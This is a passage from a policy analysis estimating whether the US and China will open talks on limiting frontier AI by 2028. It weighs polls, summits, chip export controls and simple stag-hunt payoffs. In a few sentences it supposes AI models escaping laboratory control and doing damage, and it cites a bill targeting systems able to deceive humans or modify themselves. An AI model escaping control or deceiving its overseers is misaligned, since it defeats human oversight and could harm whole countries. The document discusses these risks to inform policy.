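| Loss of control | Bessent's references to human judgment, but scepticism from Trump | Xi's ambiguous "human control", and clearer warnings from scholars |
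| The rival's decisive advantage | The AI Action Plan and chip controls | A five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology |

Both governments clearly fear misuse. Leaders on both sides have said so, the document comparison found the same fear before Mythos existed, and experts whom Lim and Kok consulted saw cybersecurity as a shared vulnerability. The two governments also agree that humans should take part in military decisions.

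Each government wants to keep the other from getting too far ahead, but this gives them opposing goals, because each would regard the other's idea of safety as defeat.

The evidence that both governments see advanced AI as dangerous is weakest for loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, but the United States signed it under Biden. Since Trump returned to office, the two governments have published no joint text that clearly names the danger. Neither is known to have ordered a company to stop training a model because it might escape control.

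### A range for 2028

Both governments already see misuse of AI as a serious danger, so the chance that they will in 2028 is well above 90%. It is much less certain that they will adopt the belief that could lead to talks on limiting AI development. They would have to do so by about the middle of 2028 for talks to begin before 2029, because officials have previously needed four to six months to arrange a first session.

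A probability of 45% seems reasonable for the United States. Trump will probably remain sceptical, but his government took about a year and a half to go from mocking safety concerns to restricting the release of American models, and roughly that much time remains. Models will also become much more capable in that time, so further incidents are likely.

If Washington comes to hold the belief, Beijing probably will too, because it could usually see the evidence that persuaded Washington. In 2023, Oliver Guest put the chance that concern would spread from American to Chinese elites within a year at about 70%. Xi's language since then supports a higher estimate, but Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to contain China supports a lower one, so two in three is a fair figure. Multiplying this by the 45% chance that Washington holds the belief by mid-2028 gives a chance of about 30% that both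 governments do.

Under less favourable assumptions, with a 35% chance that the United States is convinced and a 55% chance that China is convinced if the United States is, the chance that both are convinced is 19%. More favourable assumptions of 60% and 75% give 45%. A range of 20% to 45% therefore seems right. These figures are judgements based on the evidence above, not published forecasts.

The estimate would rise most, perhaps to 50% or more, after an acknowledged accident in which a model escaped a Chinese laboratory's control and did real damage. Chinese leaders could not dismiss such an accident as American alarm, and American officials would have a reason to raise the subject with them. On the American side, the estimate would also rise if a federal investigation described the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, or if the release framework were published and included tests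 for autonomous behaviour. An official Chinese text that defined "human control" in terms of systems their developers cannot stop would make it much clearer what Xi meant.

The estimate should fall towards 20% if models keep improving through 2027 without another incident like those of July, or if the Super Intelligence Force concludes that existing law is enough. Chinese restrictions on open-weight models would be harder to interpret. Open models are central to China's AI strategy, so restricting them would be a sacrifice, but a government that feared only criminals would have the same reason to do it.

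## Estimating whether AI will be a political priority in both capitals

Leaders have time for only a few subjects, and negotiating with a rival takes a lot of it. Even if Trump and Xi both came to fear advanced AI, they might leave it to a working group and spend their own time on tariffs. Governments knew for more than forty years that biological weapons were dangerous before they negotiated a ban on making them.

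Salience is how high an issue ranks among those competing for leaders' time and political effort. This section estimates how likely it is that, by about mid-2028, both presidents will treat catastrophic AI risk as one of the few subjects they personally pursue with each other. Catastrophic risk includes loss of control and attacks that could cripple a country. A leader who fears these things but is too busy to act would not meet the condition, nor would one who talks about AI constantly because he wants to win the race.

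### What AI competes with

AI was a minor item at the Woodside summit in 2023, and competition for the two leaders' attention is at least as strong in late 2026. Tariffs, rare earths, Taiwan and the American war with Iran, which began early in the year, are all on the agenda. In a Pew survey, 77% of Americans expected the war to last at least another six months (Kiley, Shepard et al., 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). After the Shenzhen summit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations with China.

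Most of these issues have a deadline or do visible damage. The tariff truce expires in January, and a shortage of rare earths can stop a factory within weeks. Nobody knows whether or when an AI catastrophe will happen, so officials can keep postponing the subject.

Other disputes can also make an AI deal harder to reach, as the Vietnam War did for missile talks in the 1960s. Beijing would probably ask for better chips in return for limits. But Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called America's best chips its "crown jewels" in September and said the talks with China did not cover them, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*.

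### How to measure salience

The best measures of an issue's political priority are its place on summit agendas and the rank of the official in charge, because leaders choose both themselves. The two governments differed on the first measure in 2026. Bessent named AI among the three main achievements of the May summit, while AI was seventh of eight items on China's list of results in September.

Legislation is good evidence that AI is a political priority if it advances, because members of Congress have to use time and favours to pass a bill, while introducing one takes little effort. Polls are most informative when they ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, because a list of answers reminds them of issues they would not have thought of.

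Campaign spending is harder to interpret because it can make AI more prominent in elections while making restrictions less likely. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Media attention deserves the least weight because it can rise and disappear within a week.

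### What American voters worry about

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% held this view and 8% thought it was moving too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and slightly under half wanted the same for competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

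Far fewer Americans treat AI as a leading issue. Gallup (2026) and The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked people to name the most important problem without giving them a list. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. A second AP-NORC poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), asked which issues were among the most important to people's votes.

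| Poll in 2026 | Share for AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Under 0.5%, for technology in general | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | No separate category | Inflation, 22% |
| Punchbowl News, April | 6%, including data centres | Inflation and the cost of living, 93% |
| AP-NORC, October | 35% | The economy, 85% |

The Gallup and Punchbowl polls came before the July hacking incidents and September's warnings from company heads, but the Economist/YouGov poll came after both. Its "other" category held only 2% of answers, so AI still accounted for at most 2% unless the pollsters counted it under another heading. The 35% in the AP-NORC poll shows that AI matters to many voters once someone mentions it, though the Iran war reached 64% on the same question.

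Even the 35% overstates the salience of catastrophic risk, because it includes people who care about AI for any reason. Twenty-seven percent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In the spring, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). By October, 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building one locally, according to Kiley and colleagues. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Utah teacher who was deeply concerned about AI's effects on children.

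American politicians can respond to all of these worries without talking to China. A county can refuse a data centre, and Congress can pay for retraining or restrict chatbots for children. Catastrophic risk is different because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans whatever Congress does. The large majority in favour of human control suggests that many people share this concern, but "human control" is a vague phrase, and catastrophe isn't what they think of first. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

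### Congress and the company heads

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious American bill on catastrophic AI risk so far. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban.

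The bill has little chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that the Republican Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. The bill matters mostly as a sign of what ambitious politicians expect voters to care about by 2028. In the same weeks, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both are possible Democratic candidates for president. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders telling reporters that candidates "have got to start talking about it now", which implies that most were not yet doing so.

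The heads of AI companies made the subject harder to ignore. Cappelletti lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk among those whose warnings put them at odds with Trump. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders published his bill. Trump's angry reply to the industry's warnings showed that he was at least aware of the subject.

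The Republicans nevertheless lost November's midterms over other issues. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. These results give candidates no reason to think that catastrophic AI risk decided an election.

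The result could still bring the issue more attention in Congress. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". If Democrats run the House committees from January, he would be in line to chair this one and could hold hearings on the idea, though he could not make Trump negotiate.

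### How an issue rises in Beijing

Chinese leaders don't need to win competitive elections, so an issue becomes a priority mainly when Xi and the party leadership decide it is one. Public anger can matter, particularly after an accident, but officials can censor discussion of it. The useful evidence of the leadership's priorities is what it studies, writes into plans, repeats in speeches and assigns to senior officials.

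The Politburo, the party body of about two dozen senior officials, holds regular study sessions with an expert lecture and a speech by Xi. It held only about eight a year between late 2022 and early 2025, so the choice of subject suggests what the leadership considers important. It studied AI in October 2018 and again in April 2025. The first session was mostly about growth and technological leadership. At the second, Xi also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

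He asked for much the same things in his Shanghai speech in July 2026, after Mythos and during the summer's hacking incidents. Chinese leaders repeat formulas on purpose, so the repetition shows that safety has a settled place in policy, but not that it became more urgent in the meantime. A study session devoted entirely to losing control of AI would be much stronger evidence of urgency.

Chinese government plans make AI a high priority, but for its benefits. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the current five-year plan treats AI as part of a contest for scientific leadership. Provincial officials and state companies have targets to meet under such plans. To restrict AI training, Beijing would have to change instructions it had been giving them for years, though Xi could do so without first persuading voters or a legislature.

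The choice of officials is also mixed evidence. China raised the rank of its side by replacing a Foreign Ministry department head with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but his responsibility is trade. Choosing Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology, would be stronger evidence, because Beijing would be treating AI as a subject of its own. So would choosing Cai Qi, if the rumour about him proved correct.

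### What the Treasury's role shows

The Treasury is an unusual choice to handle talks about dangerous AI. Bessent's existing channel to He Lifeng and Trump's confidence in him are the more likely reasons for its role, though the Treasury also has a stake because a model that can break into software threatens banks. Greer said in September that no government has a department of AI, which leaves open "who do you call when you have an issue".

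Bessent, one of the most powerful people in the administration, therefore handles AI alongside everything else he negotiates with China. If he has one hour left with He Lifeng and the tariff truce is about to expire, he will probably spend it on the truce. His role is good evidence that Washington wants the risk dialogue to continue, but only weak evidence that catastrophic risk has become a priority, because he took on the subject in addition to his existing job.

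Gerard Smith led the US delegation that negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union. He directed an agency that Washington had created for arms control. Appointing a full-time AI envoy with a technical staff would be a comparable commitment. Trump's Super Intelligence Force could provide such an envoy, but neither government has announced that the force will take over the talks.

### Whether attention helps

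People who want talks usually want more public attention to AI risk, and some historical evidence supports this view. Protests after the Lucky Dragon incident pressured Eisenhower over nuclear testing. Public attention also makes officials prepare, because a president who expects questions about AI at every summit needs proposals to bring.

AI has not yet become a very partisan issue, though there is a danger that it will. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Among all adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

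Bipartisan concern about the speed of AI may not survive a presidential campaign. The main bill comes from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, and Trump has already dismissed calls for restraint as a conspiracy. If the Democratic nominee makes a pause a central promise, Republican voters who share the concern may oppose a pause because they dislike the Democrats more. Trump would then find it harder to open talks on limits in 2028, when the subject would be getting the most attention.

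The other danger is that voters come to see any limit as a concession to China. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with other countries over AI, and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". After saying that, he would have to explain why the US should slow down while it is ahead. Jimmy Carter had a similar problem in 1979, when critics of SALT II, the missile treaty he had signed with Moscow, argued that it favoured the Soviets. He had to shelve Senate ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

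Attention to the danger can also change hawks' minds. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China, said in July that a treaty would "have to be on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. He reasoned that Washington could not keep holding back dangerous models for testing if China used the time to catch up, so it would have to choose between an enforceable treaty and covert action to disrupt Chinese AI. His treaty would mainly allow time to vet models before release, so negotiations over it might not quite count as talks on limiting AI development. But a president could use his argument to defend talks as a tough policy on China.

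On balance, political attention to AI probably makes talks more likely, because a president can open them without a vote and risks political damage mostly by making concessions, which he can postpone or refuse. But it could easily make an agreement harder to ratify. The effect also depends on how AI becomes salient, since an accident would frighten both US parties, while a campaign would give them a reason to disagree.

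### The chance that both leaders make room for it

Trump already spends a good deal of time on AI. He discussed it with Xi at three meetings in 2026 and created a group of senior officials to handle it. But the reason for his interest would have to change from winning to preventing a catastrophe. More capable models and the approaching election should encourage that change, while other disputes with China and voters' concern with prices make AI a lower priority. We estimate a 60% chance that catastrophic risk becomes a real priority for him by mid-2028 because we give slightly more weight to the first two factors.

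If Washington makes AI a priority, Xi will probably do the same, because he has asked for more contact on AI and the Americans would keep raising it. He could still leave the matter to trade officials, or refuse to give it priority while disputes over chips and Taiwan were going badly. A 60% chance that Washington makes AI a priority and a 65% chance that Xi follows give a joint probability of 39%, or about 40%.

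Estimates of 45% for Trump and 55% for Xi give a joint probability of 25%, while 70% and 80% give 56%. The range of roughly 25% to 55% is wide because political attention can shift much faster than beliefs about AI. A serious accident could put AI at the top of both presidents' agendas within days, and a crisis over Taiwan could displace it just as quickly.

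## Estimating whether both governments would rather cooperate than race

The third condition for talks on limits is that each government would have to prefer limiting frontier development in both countries to racing the other. Trump and Xi could both fear advanced AI, spend hours discussing it, and still conclude that the safest course is to build it first.

A government can prefer cooperating to racing but still race because it doubts that the other side would keep its word. Simple game theory helps distinguish this distrust from a lack of interest in cooperating.

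### Two games with different prospects

Suppose each government either restrains its developers or races, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the government making the choice.

| Own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each government does best if both restrain and worst if it restrains alone. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

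Let p be the probability this government assigns to the other side holding back. Holding back is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. A government that put the chance at 60% would race, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2 on average, which is more than the 4p from restraint however much the government trusts its rival. Both sides race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. To avoid this, they would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for cheating, because reassurance wouldn't make restraint the better choice for either side.

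Danger also changes the payoffs, so a government that fears AI more can cooperate with a rival it trusts less. If the risk of a disaster lowers both racing payoffs in the stag hunt by 1, racing is worth p + 1 and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A reduction of 1 does not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a reduction of 1.5 does, with a threshold of 1/2.

That calculation overstates the value of restraint, because an AI that escaped from an American laboratory could also do damage in China. If the other side's racing also takes 1 point from a restrained government, restraining alone is worth −1, and the threshold in the stag hunt rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

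Promises don't help much even in the stag hunt. A government that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it would promise restraint even though it plans to race. Its rival learns more from steps that a government planning to race would avoid, such as admitting inspectors.

The model leaves out several factors. Each country has several firms racing one another, and a government that wants restraint has to impose it on them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that in the United States private companies own the laboratories and data centres, while Congress, the courts and the states can all obstruct a president. Neither government knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, since companies keep some models private. A strict limit would also reduce AI's domestic benefits, such as economic growth, even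 if there were no rival. But real governments can restrain their companies a little, watch what happens and change course, which is less risky than the single choice in the example.

### American leadership and the case for bargaining early

The Trump administration treats American leadership in AI as a goal in its own right. Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026). During the Beijing summit he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). If he believes that, he has a reason both to talk and to race.

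Bessent's remarks would fit a stag hunt with a very high threshold. If coming second were a disaster, the payoff from restraining alone might be −4, and a government would restrain only if it were more than 6/7 sure that its rival would too, even though it would still prefer mutual restraint. Such a government would object, as Bessent did in September, that America could not pause because China would not. Trump's position looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. According to The Straits Times, he was reluctant that month to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he would rather be ahead than have both countries slow down.

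Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the United States should bargain while it is ahead. In their view, export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more compute. Ten times the compute also yields far less than ten times the performance. If the American lead is bound to shrink, Washington can get more in return for restraint now than later. They also worry that Beijing might come to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. China could respond by building a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts, which it could do much faster than the United States, or by bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan.

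The best reply is that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow, and a country that expected this would be foolish to trade it away. Brundage and Werner's prediction about the gap has held up so far, since the best public Chinese model was only about three months behind in early December 2026. They were also right that Trump's taste for deals could lead to cooperation on AI with Beijing. But he has used it to get a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which reduces America's lead.

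Other Americans fear that China would cheat. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets for their own companies by hacking. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to do. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why both countries invest so heavily in it.

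*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States talk but not sign anything. It supports regular dialogue and voluntary norms because these don't require a country to slow down while its competitor carries on. It also objects to the Treasury's role, arguing that finance ministries may agree to binding commitments and measurable targets because these look like summit results. So far, the dialogue Treasury Secretary Bessent leads is close to what R Street wants.

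Sceptics also worry about delay. Kimmel describes hawks who think China would give up very little in direct talks and drag them out to keep things as they are. This is a weaker objection than the fear of cheating. American companies could keep building during the talks, so delay would mostly hurt whichever side wanted limits more. Washington would lose something if officials held back new chip controls to keep the talks alive, but so far they have not done so.

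### Beijing's reluctance to bargain from behind

China would be negotiating as the weaker party. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. *MAD problem* links this to China's 19th-century "unequal treaties", which have made officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or keep it in the second tier.

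In the example, suppose that being stuck in second place lowers the value of mutual restraint for China by 1 point, to 3. If China thinks the United States will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth p + 2, so China has no reason to restrain itself even if it is certain that the United States will. If the danger of AI also lowers both of China's racing payoffs by 1, restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/2. A China that resented second place might therefore accept limits if it feared AI itself, or if the terms allowed it to catch up.

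McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most forceful argument that Beijing will not agree. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote it before the Beijing summit. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and said it believed it could catch up. He argued that Beijing saw safety talks as a way to get the technology it needed to do so. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never had its own Cuban missile crisis. McGuire concludes that an effective agreement is impossible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating.

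This argument is persuasive about agreements but less so about talks, because a government can negotiate over a limit it doesn't intend to accept. Chinese views are also less uniform than McGuire implies. Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of "pausing" AI development, according to *MAD problem*. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called in the spring for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Yi had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, a remark collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants a halt and looked for encouraging statements, so its collection is a poor guide to how common such views are.

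Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official quoted in The Economist, thinks Chinese concern about AI is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". Research in China is some evidence against this. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's. A country that only wanted to embarrass its rival would not need to run these tests. But the research shows what scientists worry about, and they may have little influence over what Xi would trade away.

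China may also want different things from AI than the United States does. Chinese experts tend to see it as a source of economic growth, which The Economist describes as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". The summary of *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of Ross Douthat's podcast, contrasts an American focus on superintelligence with a Chinese one on practical uses such as relieving labour shortages. If that is right, Beijing could accept a ceiling on the largest training runs without giving up much, provided that its factories and hospitals could keep using models below the ceiling. But a government that saw AI mainly as a useful industrial technology might also see little point in admitting inspectors to guard against superintelligence. The contrast is also too simple, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying hard to reach the frontier.

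Who gained from a limit would depend on its form. A ceiling on compute or capability would stop American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up to it, whereas a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead. Friedman thinks this is the main problem with the slowdown in *AI 2040*, which gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. He expects Washington to reject those terms, but a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Even if both governments feared a disaster equally, they could disagree about who should keep the lead, and Chinese leaders might prefer weaker AI under their own control.

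Friedman's argument against a grand bargain is hard to rebut, but he is more hopeful about narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Governments also often start negotiating before they know whether any terms would suit both sides. For example, the long dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban took place during negotiations.

### Chip controls as leverage or obstacle

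Better access to American chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer China in return for limits. Chinese officials asked for it in Geneva in 2024, and it was among Xi's main requests in September 2026. But the United States has been reducing that access since the autumn.

In January 2026, the US government loosened its chip export policy with a rule setting terms for licensed sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). The rule capped shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China.

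BIS intends its November rule on overseas data centres to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200s. Training a frontier model may take more than ten times as many chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

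Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts many deals with American companies. The public can comment until 19 January, so the terms may still change.

Congress is close to adding restrictions of its own. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval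 needed to attach the bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already attacked the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

McGuire thinks such controls would eventually make a deal possible. He estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, and that much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on America's. The only alternatives he sees are to loosen the controls and trust China, or to wait for an AI disaster that changes Beijing's mind.

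McGuire's plan could make both governments less willing to accept limits. When China was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons, it built more of them and declined to negotiate limits, and it could respond the same way to a wider gap in AI. The United States might lose interest in restraint if it were two years ahead. Tighter controls could even help China in the long run. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* sets out the argument, made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang among others, that controls speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, but Brundage and Werner, who did not, think that controls pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Even if McGuire is right, building the lead would take a year or more, leaving little time for talks before 2029.

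The controls would also give Washington leverage if it were willing to trade them away, but few Americans in the debate want to do so. McGuire would keep export controls out of the dialogue. Singer, who is much more hopeful about talks, says the United States should reject any deal that offers "chips for safety". Greer has said that America's best chips are not under discussion. Their reluctance makes sense, because chips that made mutual restraint more attractive to China would also help it race if the deal collapsed, and Washington could not take them back.

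Rented compute is different because a supplier can switch it off. The November rule may have given Washington something to bargain with, since officials can grant licences for remote access and later decline to renew them. The Treasury helped write the rule and leads the AI dialogue, so Bessent is well placed to connect the two if Trump wants him to. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would be harder to trade away because Congress would impose it. If it became law around the new year, it would last until at least mid-2028, which is about when the presidents would need to agree to talks on limits for a first session to take place before 2029. The final text might let the president waive the ban, which would make it more useful in a negotiation.

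The rule and the bills have not stopped official contact. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons but still negotiated limits on them. At present, the controls are better evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead than that it is preparing to bargain. They make talks on limits less likely but do not rule them out.

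### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, for an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He asked both groups to score twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue from 1 to 5, both for feasibility (the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

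Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50% feasible. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed to a statement. The other was using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

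Four subjects ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: AI's potential to help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. None of them necessarily involves restricting development.

Thirteen people is a tiny sample, and Kimmel found most of them through his own professional contacts. The former officials were all American, so the poll is weak evidence about Chinese preferences. Kimmel also asked about progress, and talks on limits could begin without making any. Still, the officials are probably the better guide to what the two governments will do, because they have seen promising dialogues with China fail, while the participants in unofficial dialogues have spent time with Chinese experts who already care about AI safety. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term and recommends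 starting with exchanges of information about incidents and risks.

### Wanting to talk without wanting limits

A government may join talks for reasons that have nothing to do with restraint. Kimmel suggests that either side might want to announce something positive after a difficult summit, look like a responsible power, or delay binding rules. A government might also hope to learn about the other side's technology, as former American officials have recommended, or to win concessions on chips, as McGuire suspects China does.

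Each side also suspects the other of this. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times before the September talks, expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and thought Trump was courting China to help his party in the midterm elections. The dialogue has continued for a few weeks since the midterms, which is slight evidence against his view of Trump's motive. But the tighter chip rule also came after the vote, and Chen was right that Washington would not give ground on technology.

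Insincere talks on limits would still count under the definition used here, so the third condition is not strictly necessary, as the Baruch Plan talks showed. But insincerity probably leads more often to a risk dialogue. A government that wants information, delay or good publicity can get all three by exchanging views. If it accepted an agenda that included a cap on training, its own companies would object, and it might come under pressure to agree to a cap.

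China has somewhat more reason than the United States to negotiate over limits it does not want. A proposal to cap training would appeal to countries that worry about American power, and refusing it would embarrass Washington. But talks require both governments to accept the agenda, and a US administration that rejected the idea of limits could decline.

Talks that start for selfish reasons can also broaden. Robert Wright of NonZero expects the dialogue to grow naturally as AI advances, if the two governments can keep it going and avoid a crisis over something else. He argues that AI threats cross borders so easily that no country can protect itself through national policy alone. This is a good reason for both governments to keep meeting, but it supports sharing warnings and tests, which they already plan to do, at least as strongly as it supports limits.

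### The chance that both would prefer restraint

The condition holds if, by about mid-2028, each government would prefer a reciprocal limit on frontier development to continued racing, provided it expected the other to comply. The United States is currently the bigger obstacle. Trump's opposition to guardrails, the US desire to lead in AI and the new chip controls suggest that it would refuse. A 30% chance that it will change its mind seems reasonable, because Bessent's main objection to a pause was that China would not join, and because more American officials may come to see the technology itself as dangerous.

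If Washington came to prefer mutual restraint, China would probably agree in principle, since a ceiling on AI development would hold back the leader first and some Chinese diplomats have already raised the idea of a pause. But China also fears being locked into second place and dislikes inspections, so its agreement is far from certain. If there is a 60% chance that Beijing would share Washington's preference, the probability that both governments would prefer restraint is 18%.

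Most of the 18% probability that both governments would rather cooperate than race comes from futures in which both see advanced AI as dangerous. Assuming a 50% chance of a shared preference for restraint in those futures and a 5% chance in all others gives roughly the same figure. Lower estimates of 20% for Washington and 45% for Beijing reduce the joint probability to 9%, while higher estimates of 45% and 75% raise it to 34%. These judgements support a range of about 10% to 35%.

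## Which limits could be negotiated and checked

The 18% estimate that both governments would prefer restraint assumed that each expected the other to comply. In practice, each would want proof, because a rival that secretly broke a limit would gain an advantage. Officials therefore have little reason to propose limits they cannot check. Better detection helped start both the nuclear test ban talks and SALT.

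Governments do not need a finished system of checks before they start talking, as the long dispute over test ban inspections showed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that good checks could help bring about agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy work now could reduce the costs and security worries that might otherwise deter governments. For talks to open by 2028, officials would need to be able to discuss a limit seriously, even if they could not yet enforce it.

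### A halt, a managed slowdown and a shared pace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 (Scher et al.) comes closest to a complete halt. It would cap training at 10^24 FLOP for new models and limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Developers of medium-sized models could use only training methods on an approved list.

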